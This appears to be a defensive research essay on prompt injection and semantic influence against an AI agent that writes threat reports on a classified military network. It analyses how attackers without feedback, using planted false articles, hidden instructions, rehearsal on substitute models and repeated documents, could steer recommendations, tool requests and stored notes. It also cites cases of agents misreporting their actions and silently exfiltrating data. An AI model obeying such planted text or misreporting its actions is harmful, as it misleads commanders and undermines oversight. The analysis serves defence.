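Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. The attacker corrupts the material the model learns from, and the damage stays in the model's weights after the corrupt document is gone. Libicki foresaw a learning system that makes a bad decision only when it meets one very specific input, so its owner may never find the fault. Semantic influence leaves a trained model unchanged, so deleting the document and starting again with a clean context removes the effect. An agent with persistent memory falls between these two cases. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam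 and colleagues (2026) planted false records of earlier work in such a memory. The model stayed the same, but the records were still in memory at the next task. This is still semantic influence, and it lasts until someone deletes the records.

Ordinary error can occur without an adversary. For example, the agent can misread an honest article and write "no action". It makes such mistakes with the harmless text too, so they appear in both terms of the difference and cancel.

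### Hard cases

Suppose the enclave receives a message that seems to come from the cell's own headquarters. It says that another unit is already watching the road and that the drone should go elsewhere. A careful human analyst would believe it. This is semantic influence, because the drone would have stayed if a routine message had arrived instead. It also involves deception, since the agent obeys the instruction only because it is wrong about who sent it. A reliable check on the sender would stop this attack without any change to the model.

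To learn whether the agent is more vulnerable to the forged order than the cell's analysts are, the cell would have to measure the same difference for them. If the message moves the analysts' decisions by 70 points and the agent's by 72, nearly all of the problem existed before the cell started using the agent.

A true document can also mislead. For example, the adversary might draw attention to a genuine repair notice for the road. The work closes only one lane, but the notice doesn't mention that trucks can still pass, so the agent infers that nothing will move on Thursday. Fact-checking would find nothing wrong, because every sentence the agent read was accurate. Libicki's definition still fits, because it requires the answer, not the input, to be at variance with reality. The difference in the formula is also positive, but it would be just as large if a local paper had printed the notice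 in good faith. Establishing whether an adversary was behind the effect therefore requires other evidence.

An attacker may plant text requesting output the agent would have produced anyway, as on the quiet morning. The text's influence is then close to zero. A tester could try to exclude such cases by running the agent once with harmless text and once with the planted text, and counting a success only when just the second run produces the attacker's output. This is much better than using the raw success rate, but it can still overcount when outputs vary by chance. If an agent writes "no action" in 30% of runs whatever it reads, then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of independent pairs will look like successes. Just as many pairs will change in the opposite direction, so subtracting them gives the correct result of zero.

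A finding of zero influence can also be misleading. Each of the two false reports may be enough on its own to produce "no action". If so, replacing only one leaves the output the same, so neither has any influence by itself, although together they have a great deal. The cell should therefore test everything it suspects of coming from one adversary as a group. A planted instruction that changed nothing on a quiet morning may also still be in the files when the trucks appear, and could change the output then.

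### When influence becomes control

In *Conquest in Cyberspace* (2007), Libicki associated control with the syntactic layer, where the contest is over whose commands the machine follows, and influence with the semantic layer. He warned that reaching people with a message does not necessarily change what they believe.

The line between influence and control is less clear when an agent obeys planted instructions, because a message can then act as a command. By a reasonable standard, an adversary has control if it can choose among several outputs and has, for each one, a text that makes that output nearly certain whatever other evidence the cell holds. The false road reports meet neither condition. They push in only one direction, they succeed in 58 runs out of 100, and they stop working if the cell has intercepted the order to move, because the effect of a falsehood is limited by the agent's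 other evidence. Planted instructions that the agent obeys come much closer to control, because a text that can get one network address blocked can probably get another blocked by naming it instead.

But an adversary may not need control. If it wants a single convoy to pass on a particular Thursday, raising the chance of "no action" from 12% to 58% could be well worth the effort of writing two articles.

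A difference in percentage points can also understate the danger of rare but dangerous tool requests. If an agent makes 100 such decisions a day, a rise from 0.1% to 1% means about one wrongly blocked address every day instead of one every ten days. That rise is only 0.9 percentage points. *AttriGuard* (2026) instead measures a "control effect" as the change in the logarithm of a tool call's probability, and on that scale this equals a rise from 9% to 90%. *AttriGuard* compares the agent with an imagined one that still uses documents as evidence but is no longer steered by them. The imagined agent would presumably still treat a false road report as evidence, so the measure is better suited to instructions the agent obeys than to falsehoods it believes.

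Control also requires the adversary to know what its text will do. In a 1994 Pentagon war game that Libicki watched, neither side could work out how the other's information systems fitted together, so nobody could prove which proposed operations would succeed, or even what success would mean.

### The objection from military deception

A soldier might say that semantic influence is not new. Armies have long forged orders, lit fires in empty camps and let the enemy capture false plans. In the 1990s, the US military's definition of command-and-control warfare already listed military deception alongside electronic warfare and physical destruction. Schneier wrote that none of the semantic attacks he described was new. On this view, the enclave has an ordinary deception problem, and putting a language model in the middle only changes what the problem is called.

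The objection is correct about a forged order that would fool a good analyst. Most believed falsehoods and shifts in emphasis are also old problems, and a one-way link never protected human readers from them either.

The comparison with a human analyst fails for texts that would influence the agent but not the analyst. An analyst who finds a sentence in a newspaper telling them how to finish their threat report will not obey it. They will probably show it to a colleague, which would expose the adversary. An agent may comply without mentioning it. The risk that a clumsy attempt will alert the target has always restrained deceivers, and an agent that complies silently removes that risk.

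Replacing analysts with agents can also reduce the number of independent readers. Ten analysts with different habits and memories will not all fall for the same trick, but ten cells running the same model with the same instructions may well do so. Libicki predicted that computers would be easier to con than people "for a long time to come". A cell can test whether that still holds for the best current models by having an agent read the same morning's documents 200 times, with two articles changed in half the readings and no memory of the previous ones, which is impossible with a human analyst.

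## How an attacker can steer without hearing back

A security tester is most likely to dispute the argument's fourth premise, that an attacker can gain without hearing back. Attackers seldom get a text right the first time, so they look at what the model does, change the wording and try again. Many of the highest success rates in the research come from attackers who could do this dozens or hundreds of times. An attacker outside the diode can't do this with the enclave's agent.

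### Open-loop and closed-loop control

A closed-loop controller measures the system it is steering and uses the measurement to choose its next action, as a thermostat does with a heater. An open-loop controller acts without measuring, like a timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning. An adversary on the outer side of a diode is an open-loop controller because nothing comes back through the diode for it to measure.

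Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can gain by measuring. They judge control by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a system's possible states have probabilities *p*ᵢ, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

counted in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let *X* be the system's state before the controller acts, *X*′ its state afterwards and *C* the action the controller chooses. The reduction in entropy is Δ*H* = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′), and the theorem is

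Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Here Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction in uncertainty that any blind action can achieve across all starting probabilities. The mutual information, *I*(*X*; *C*), is the number of bits the controller has learned about the state and used in choosing its action, which is zero for a controller that doesn't observe the state. Each bit the controller gains by observing therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than blind control could.

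Their example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. For the enclave, let *X* be the recommendation the agent would write without the adversary's text, and suppose "escalate" and "no action" are equally likely, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit.

| Adversary's action | Bits learned first | Recommendation afterwards | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip it, without looking | 0 | Either, equally likely | 0 |
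| Look, then flip it only if it is "escalate" | 1 | Always "no action" | 1 |
| Set it to "no action", without looking | 0 | Always "no action" | 1 |

If an agent is equally likely to recommend "escalate" or "no action", blindly swapping the two leaves those probabilities unchanged. An adversary that can only swap them must therefore see the recommendation first to control the result, and the one bit of information it learns equals the one bit of uncertainty it removes. It doesn't need to see anything if it can set the recommendation directly. Touchette and Lloyd note in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that an action which sends both states to the same value requires no information.

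Injected text usually directs the agent to a specific result the attacker wants, whatever the agent was about to write. The two road reports also push in only one direction. An attacker could plant an instruction to reverse the recommendation, but it would be useless to an attacker who can't see the agent's output. Researchers also score attacks by whether they produce a specific result. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, counted a success only when the agent called one particular tool with settings they had fixed in advance.

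The adversary also has much of the information it needs. It knows when its convoy will move and along which road, so it knows which answer it wants from the agent and on which morning. Setting the agent's output is harder when the output the adversary wants depends on something only the enclave knows. For example, to make the agent block the address that the cell's units use most, the adversary first has to find out which address that is.

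Applying the theorem to an AI agent is an interpretation. Touchette and Lloyd had physical systems in mind, and their theorem limits entropy reduction, not an attacker's gain. They say that control takes more than limiting entropy. A text that made the agent always write "escalate" would remove the whole bit of entropy but ruin the adversary's plan. Entropy can also rise while the adversary does better. In the invented test on the convoy morning, the false reports raised "no action" from 12 runs in 100 to 58. This helped the adversary a great deal but raised the entropy from 0.53 to 0.98 bits, because a fairly predictable recommendation became nearly a coin toss.

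The theorem also leaves out an attacker's uncertainty about which text will work. Its formula assumes that the controller can pick its best blind action, but an attacker with ten drafts may not know which one would reliably set the recommendation. Much of what attackers learn from feedback is how their own text affects the model, and the theorem does not count the value of that knowledge.

### What feedback is worth

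An attacker who sees an agent's replies may get it to reveal its standing instructions, and can work out its tools and their names from its behaviour. The attacker also learns which attempts worked, and can build on them or stop sending.

Tests often give attackers much of the knowledge they need. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The contestants saw the conversation their text would go into and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers point out that real attackers would usually have to find this out for themselves. Even a test without feedback may therefore give attackers knowledge that an adversary outside the enclave doesn't have.

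Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, varied what an attacker could see while keeping the number of attempts fixed. They trained a model to attack an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The attacker could plant up to three injections during each of 1,187 tasks. It succeeded in 38.75% of tasks when it saw the agent's actions and the record of its own earlier attempts, and in 29.57% when it saw neither. When it could not see how the agent's behaviour had changed but had everything else, it succeeded in 36.82%, so watching the agent react seems to account for only about 2 of the 9 percentage points between the first two results.

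These results could overstate or understate how much the diode helps. The attacker had trained with feedback, so it may have been unusually weak without any, which would exaggerate the diode's benefit. The results could also understate that benefit, because three attempts give an attacker little room to learn from feedback. The paper also includes a proof that feedback can never lower the success rate of the best possible attacker, because that attacker could ignore it, but the proof doesn't establish that feedback raises the rate.

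Studies that allow more attempts report larger gains. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed texts with texts that the attacker revises after seeing the result. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged over a range of defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *BrowseSafe++*. They took injections that had appeared on real websites and replayed them unchanged against seven models. These succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. When AI attackers revised the texts after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

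Those comparisons overstate the effect of feedback, because the revised attacks also had more attempts and, in the website study, a more capable writer. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback and disguise separately on Qwen3.5-27B, using tasks in which the attacker wanted a directly harmful action. A bare instruction never worked. Revising it with feedback raised the success rate to 18.33%. Disguising it once, based on attacks from past public competitions, raised the rate to 24.17% without feedback. Using both raised it to 66.67%. An attacker outside a diode can still use the disguise, but can't get the large extra gain from combining it with feedback.

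Against the most robust models, feedback may matter more than anything else. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 16 AI attackers, working in teams that shared notes, up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon played both attacker and defender, the attackers broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. Weaker Gemini models, given 150 attempts, broke none. By contrast, texts reused from the public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. These results are not directly comparable, because the scenarios were different and the researchers had switched off Gemini's external defences.

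The same study measured how much attackers gain from knowing which earlier attacks worked. The defender was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the attackers began with no successful texts to draw on. The defender resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attackers started afresh each time, but in only 5% when they could carry each success forward to later scenarios. In both cases, the attackers had feedback within each scenario. An adversary outside the diode can't build up a stock of successful texts from its attacks on the enclave, because it doesn't know which of its documents succeeded.

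Feedback can also be useless. In *RAISED* (2026), an attack program that learns from its successes never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly warns that such a failure doesn't prove a model is robust. Feedback probably helps most when attacks occasionally succeed. An attacker doesn't need replies if the first text nearly always works, and may learn nothing from them if every attempt fails in the same way.

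### Rehearsing elsewhere and watching from outside

An adversary that can't experiment on the enclave can use a similar system instead. *Learning to Inject* (2026) treats this as the realistic case. The attacker prepares text on substitute models and tasks, then uses it on a target it can't observe. Several companies in the Pentagon's classified-network agreements also sell models to the public, so an adversary could test text on a model closely related to the enclave's, and revise it as often as it liked before sending any documents.

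Whether the text then works depends a good deal on the substitute. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on two small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, and concluded that the need to query the target itself remains "a meaningful barrier". Stronger substitutes do better. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model in that comparison, worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An adversary that doesn't know which model the enclave runs should therefore develop its attack on the most robust model it can get. All these models are now old, and the pattern could be different for current ones.

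Practice within one model family also has limits. Kurakin and colleagues collected successful strategies by attacking an older Gemini model and gave them to attackers facing Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a weaker attacker, this practice cut the share of scenarios the target resisted from 91% to 73%. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, it made almost no difference (35% against 34%), presumably because that model could find the same strategies by itself. Here too the attackers had feedback from the target, so the figures measure how much practice adds to feedback, not whether it can replace it.

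Not knowing the exact task seems to handicap an attacker less than not knowing the model. Hofer and colleagues found that text prepared for many tasks at once also worked on new ones. *ObliInjection* (2025) comes closer to the enclave's situation, because its attacker controls only one of several sources that a model reads together and doesn't know their order. In each of three collections, text prepared on 10 tasks was tested on 90 unseen tasks, and average success rates were between 96.1% and 97.6%. However, the attacker had access to the target models when preparing the text, so these rates apply to an adversary that has already solved the problem of the unknown model. The adversary can also guess much of the enclave's task, since an intelligence cell near a contested road will be reporting on threats.

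The adversary can get some feedback by watching what happens outside the enclave. It can see where the drone is, and if the agent has an address blocked, it can see traffic to that address from the cell's units stop.

This feedback is slow and crude. A single yes-or-no observation gives at most 1 bit of information, and less when one answer is much more common. The drone may also be absent because of bad weather or a more urgent job elsewhere, and the adversary usually can't see the report or the reason for the absence. A few weeks of watching might distinguish a text that works half the time from one that never works. But a text that works 2% of the time would succeed on average once in 50 mornings, which the adversary would have trouble telling from chance.

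### Sending many documents

An adversary without feedback can also send more text. If each document has a probability *p* of producing the desired output, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attacker plants 50 documents and each independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A 2% rate is plausible for some models, since between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded in the public competition, depending on the model. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts runs from 22% to 99%.

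However, the 50 attempts are probably not independent. The same model reads every document under the same standing instructions, so if one version of a trick fails, the next will probably fail too. In the extreme case, an adversary has a 2% chance of having found a trick that always works and a 98% chance of having found one that never works. Sending 50 copies then has a 2% chance of success, the same as sending one.

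In the website study, attackers succeeded against all seven models on 27.73% of the tasks, although they had worked on each model separately. If success on one model had been unrelated to success on another, the expected share would be about 12%, the product of the seven success rates. Some tasks were evidently much easier to attack than others. This is a correlation between models, not between repeated attempts on one model, but it counts against treating repeated attempts as independent.

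Documents that the agent reads together can also change one another's influence, which the formula does not account for. Several articles saying that the road is closed may persuade the agent more than one would, because they seem to confirm each other. But several planted instructions may work less well than one, by making the agent suspicious of the whole batch.

Each extra document also gives the cell another chance to notice the attack. Suppose each document has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of being noticed by an analyst or triggering a filter, again independently of the others.

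| Documents sent | At least one works (2% each) | At least one attracts notice (1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |

One success produces only one wrong recommendation, but one discovery can expose the whole campaign, because the cell keeps its incoming documents and can search them for similar ones. The cell could also learn which road the adversary cares about. An attacker with feedback can stop after its first success, but one without it has to keep sending documents and risking discovery even after it has succeeded.

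Timing limits the method further. Sending all 50 documents on Thursday morning would make them a quarter of everything the cell receives. Spreading them over 25 days, two a day, would be far less conspicuous, but unless the agent keeps a memory from day to day, only the documents it reads for Thursday's report can help the convoy.

### How much the diode costs the attacker

The diode probably does little to hinder an adversary who relies on believable falsehoods. The adversary can write the two road reports without knowing the agent's tool names or instructions, and can check them in advance by asking any competent reader, human or machine, whether they suggest that the road is closed. The adversary still doesn't know what other evidence the cell has, such as an intercepted order, which would defeat the reports. The experiments above mostly measured planted instructions, so they don't show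 how much the diode hinders this kind of attack.

For planted instructions, how much an attacker loses by working without feedback depends heavily on the model. In the experiment by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, on a small model, an attacker without feedback kept about three-quarters of its successes. Against a model like Gemini 4 Argon, it could lose most of them. Its success rate there must fall between that of reused public texts, which hardly ever work on such models, and that of an attacker who can observe the results of 320 attempts, which succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Careful rehearsal on the right public model might bring the rate close to the upper end of that range. The rate may stay near the lower end if the attacker doesn't know which model the enclave runs, or if the enclave's version differs much from anything on sale.

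Not knowing the agent's task hinders an attacker more when the goal is a tool request than when it is a recommendation. An attacker can push for a recommendation of "no action" without knowing anything about the enclave's software, but a request to block an address has to name the right tool and contain the right address. Even attackers who get feedback find it harder to cause actions than to change answers. In the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, such attackers succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of the tasks that only required a changed answer and on 7.90% of those that required a change in an application. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%.

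The lack of feedback hinders the adversary most when it wants something rare that leaves no visible trace, such as the omission of one unit from one report. It can't practise on the enclave beforehand, sending 50 versions on the same morning would be conspicuous, and it can't judge the result afterwards by whether a drone appears. If it doesn't know the model either, it has little to go on except what has worked on other systems.

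## How influence leaves through reports, recommendations and tool requests

An adversary who gets a text past the diode gains nothing until the text changes what the enclave produces. In the example enclave, the text can change the threat report, the recommendation at the end of the report, a tool request, or the notes the agent keeps for later use.

One of the adversary's documents, an article on a local news site, falsely reports that the road is closed for repairs until Saturday. Further down, it contains text meant for any AI system that reads the page. The guard passes the file as clean, the diode carries it in, and on Thursday morning the agent reads it along with the other 199.

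### Reports

Omission is the hardest effect to notice. Three genuine press reports mention fuel trucks near the road, but the agent has read that the road is closed, so it leaves the trucks out as irrelevant. If the day's documents average 500 words, the agent reduces 100,000 words to a 500-word page. It leaves out nearly everything, so a missing sentence about fuel trucks looks like the thousands of sentences it was right to drop. Software that traces each claim to its source, as Lumbra's does, doesn't help, because a claim missing from the report has no source link.

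The agent may instead report the trucks in vaguer terms, changing "Fuel trucks have gathered beside the road" to "local media mention some vehicle activity in the area". Both sentences are accurate, but a commander who would have asked for a closer look after reading the first may overlook the second. The change is hard to object to because an honest agent should also hedge when its sources conflict, as they do on this morning.

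The agent's report can also convey too much confidence. Suppose two other news sites reprint the article, and the agent writes that three sources confirm the closure. Suppose also that the cell initially puts the chance of a closure at 10%, and that a press report of one is four times as likely to appear if the road is closed as if it is open. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the chance to 88%. Three copies of one article would multiply the odds by only 4 and raise the chance to 31%. The commander can't tell from the word "confirm" which figure is right.

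### Recommendations

The recommendation reduces the page further, in this cell to one of two answers. If the agent's assessment was close to the point where the answer changes, a slight shift can reverse the recommendation while leaving the rest of the report almost the same.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, describes larger decision-support systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander. A false input can affect any of these steps. Suppose the agent ranks places to send the drone by the chance of seeing hostile vehicles there: 50% at the road, 30% at a bridge and 25% at a depot. After reading the article, it lowers its estimate for the road to 20%, which moves the road from first place to third. If the commander's screen shows only the top two places, the road no longer appears. The commander then chooses freely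 between the bridge and the depot, and may see no sign that anyone influenced the decision.

Planted text can also leave an option on the list but make its description less attractive. Wood and colleagues warn that framing effects, in which rewording the same options changes people's choices, may undermine commanders' judgment. For example, planted text could lead the agent to describe a flight to the road as "diverting a scarce aircraft" and a flight to the bridge as "maintaining coverage". The closest measurement of this effect is the recommendation experiment by Wang and colleagues, which left the facts about the options unchanged.

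### Tool requests

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of a defence that works inside the model, distinguishes three effects of injected text on tool requests. Each effect has a counterpart in the enclave.

| What goes wrong | Example in the enclave | What a list of the tools used would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool ("tool hijack") | The commander wants only a summary, but the agent also asks to block a network address | A tool that nobody asked for |
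| Right tool, wrong arguments ("parameter manipulation") | The commander wants the drone over the fuel trucks, but the agent gives coordinates 12 km away | Nothing unusual |
| Stray text in a harmless call ("contamination") | The agent sends the drone to the right place but copies the false closure into the request's remarks field | Nothing unusual |

A request with the wrong arguments is harder to catch than one for the wrong tool, because the commander expects a drone request and receives one. Only someone who compares the coordinates with the trucks' position would notice the error. The two failures also seem to arise at different times. When the model was going to request the wrong tool, Russinovich could detect from its internal activity that it would follow the injected text while it was still reading the document, but when the arguments were going to be wrong, he could detect this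 only as the model wrote the argument.

Russinovich reports contamination but does not count it as a successful attack, which is reasonable if nobody uses the stray text. In the enclave, however, the drone's operator reads the remarks field. The closure reported there looks like something the cell has established, and the operator may pass it on.

An agent can also misreport what it has done. In one scenario from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Injected text, posing as a change in the platform's policy, has the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted the five-star one. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small open model summarise web pages containing hidden instructions. In successful attacks, the model sent private data to the attacker's server and then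 usually gave the user a harmless-looking answer. Checks that looked only at the answer missed 95% of these attacks.

The diode would stop that leak over its own link, but the agent could still send the drone elsewhere and report that it is over the trucks. The commander would have to read the tool request itself to discover that the report was false.

### Notes for later use

Suppose the agent reads the article on Monday and writes itself a note: "Local press reports the road closed until Saturday." On Tuesday, it tidies its notes and shortens this one to "Road closed until Saturday." By Thursday, the line looks like one of the agent's own findings, and the adversary doesn't need a document in that morning's batch.

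A claim can also lose its source within a single long task, as it did in Tuesday's tidying. When the text nearly fills the model's context, the surrounding software may replace the older parts with a summary, a step known as context compaction. The summary may keep the claim but drop its source. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) covers a related problem with permissions.

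Stored notes also make influence harder to measure. The closure claim began in the untrusted input *u*, but once the agent treats its notes as trusted, the claim is part of *t*, which the integrity condition holds fixed. If the cell tests Thursday's documents by swapping the suspicious ones for harmless articles, the recommendation may stay at "no action" because of the note, and the cell will detect no influence. To detect it, the cell would have to rerun the test with notes from before the adversary's first document.

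### The confused deputy

The adversary has no authority to move the drone, but the agent does. When the agent follows the planted text, it uses that authority for the adversary's purpose. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a lightly altered account of events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

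*The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a program that turned source code into something a computer could run. Users could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output. The compiler also updated the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to. If a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

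Every check worked as designed. The compiler had the user's permission to write in the user's directory and the system's permission to write to the billing file. It used the system's permission to carry out the user's request. The enclave's agent does the same when a news article leads it to move the drone. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes these as cases in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

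*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences between an agent and the compiler. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority is spread along a chain of people, services and other agents. The adversary's request arrives inside a document or email, whereas the compiler's user had to issue a command. This last difference matters most for the enclave, because the author of a news article can get a request to the agent without an account there, while the user who caused the trouble at Tymshare needed an account on the machine.

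The same paper gives an example of such a chain. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave permission only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Similarly, the drone's control software can verify that the request came from the cell's agent, but not that a news article led to it.

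*DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the root cause to the handover, where a subtask receives more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. An agent that only summarises the press doesn't need access to the drone, and without that access it can't misuse the drone directly. But the article can still influence where the drone goes through the agent's report. If the commander reads that the road is closed and sends the drone to the bridge, the commander becomes the deputy, unknowingly using real authority for the adversary's purpose.

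### How an output takes on the enclave's standing

The commander is far more likely to act on the closure after reading about it in the threat report than after seeing it on an obscure news site. The report has the cell's name and format, and it arrives through the same system as the commander's other classified reading. If the agent has dropped the words "according to a local news site", nothing on the page distinguishes the claim from one based on the cell's own sensors.

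The classification marking can add to this effect. Many classified networks treat everything on them as if it were as secret as the most secret data they hold. On a Secret network that does this, a summary of a public web page counts as Secret until someone reviews and releases it. The marking controls who may read the summary and is unrelated to its accuracy, but a reader may assume that Secret information took some effort to obtain. The report's appearance does not show the low integrity of the article behind it.

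The claim can gain more credibility as people pass it on. Headquarters reads the cell's report and mentions the closure in its own summary. A neighbouring unit reads that summary and includes the closure in a message to the cell. The cell now has what looks like independent military confirmation of something the adversary made up. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it predates AI agents. Agents could speed it up because, as *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out, they may accept one another's summaries without checking the authority behind them.

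### The objection that a human decides

The obvious reply is that a person must approve every drone movement and every order. When the Department of War announced Agent Network, the department's chief AI officer promised "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for Brazil's armed forces, under which a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. The agents in that design could suggest blocking network addresses, which is also what the enclave's second tool does.

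Approval of this kind helps when the agent requests the wrong tool. A commander who asked for a summary and instead gets a request to block headquarters' address will refuse it and investigate.

Human approval is much less useful against a false recommendation of "no action". A recommendation to escalate leads to orders that someone has to sign, but after a recommendation of "no action" there may be nothing to approve. The department can keep its promise that commanders are in charge of every decision even if a commander never learns that there was a decision to make.

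When a recommendation reaches a person, the outcome depends on how readily that person follows it. Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine's output automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and its cases include Army and Navy air-defence incidents. Estimates of how common the bias is vary widely between experiments.

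The most encouraging results come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Each cadet had ten trials with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most answers, the cadet received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep the answer or change it. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which ran the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

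When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier trials, the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The researchers think military education may explain the difference but say they can't prove it, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they told them that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no clear difference. The researchers regard this as good judgment, and in general it is. But an agent on a classified network will normally have passed extensive tests, and it will keep that reputation even after it reads the adversary's article.

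*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Its participants, who were not soldiers, saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

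When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3% of cases in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from whether people could check the advice. In the easier aircraft trials, participants could compare the picture with a guide. In the missile task, the evidence was no longer on the screen, and participants' average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. Military training can't be the main explanation, because the civilians in the aircraft study had none and still mostly resisted the wrong advice. The gap is also smaller than it looks. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot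 disagreed with the participant, while the aircraft study's rates cover all easier trials with wrong AI advice, including those where the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed.

A commander who gets one page instead of 200 documents can't see the evidence, so the situation is closer to the missile task. Naming an answer can also be enough to make people choose it. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group. Almost none of those working without AI chose the person labelled C, but 35% of those told that an AI had identified C did, making C the most common choice. When the researchers asked that 35% why, all of them said they had trusted the AI.

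### Errors that nothing flags

In all of these experiments, people could accept or reject the machine's opinion, but a report that leaves out the fuel trucks gives the commander nothing to reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design couldn't measure failures to act when a system raises no alarm. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A commander may therefore feel less need to double-check a recommendation of "no action" than one to "escalate".

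The nearest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't resolve (79%), they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the errors that made the tests fail.

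People were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came right after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds for commanders, one uneventful morning could undo much of the effect of a warning about false reports.

Telling reviewers to distrust the agent is also risky, because they may reject correct outputs. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin attribute the error partly to the crew rejecting what their combat system told them, which was that the aircraft was civilian.

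### What a reviewer can learn from a "clear" report

Suppose a threat is present on 20% of mornings. An honest agent still makes mistakes, and reports "clear" on 10% of the mornings with a threat and on 95% of those without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a clear report conceals a threat is

P(threat | clear) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%.

Now suppose that injected text turns half of the agent's correct warnings into "clear" and changes nothing on mornings without a threat.

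| Per 1,000 mornings | Honest agent | With injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present, report is "clear" | 20 | 110 |
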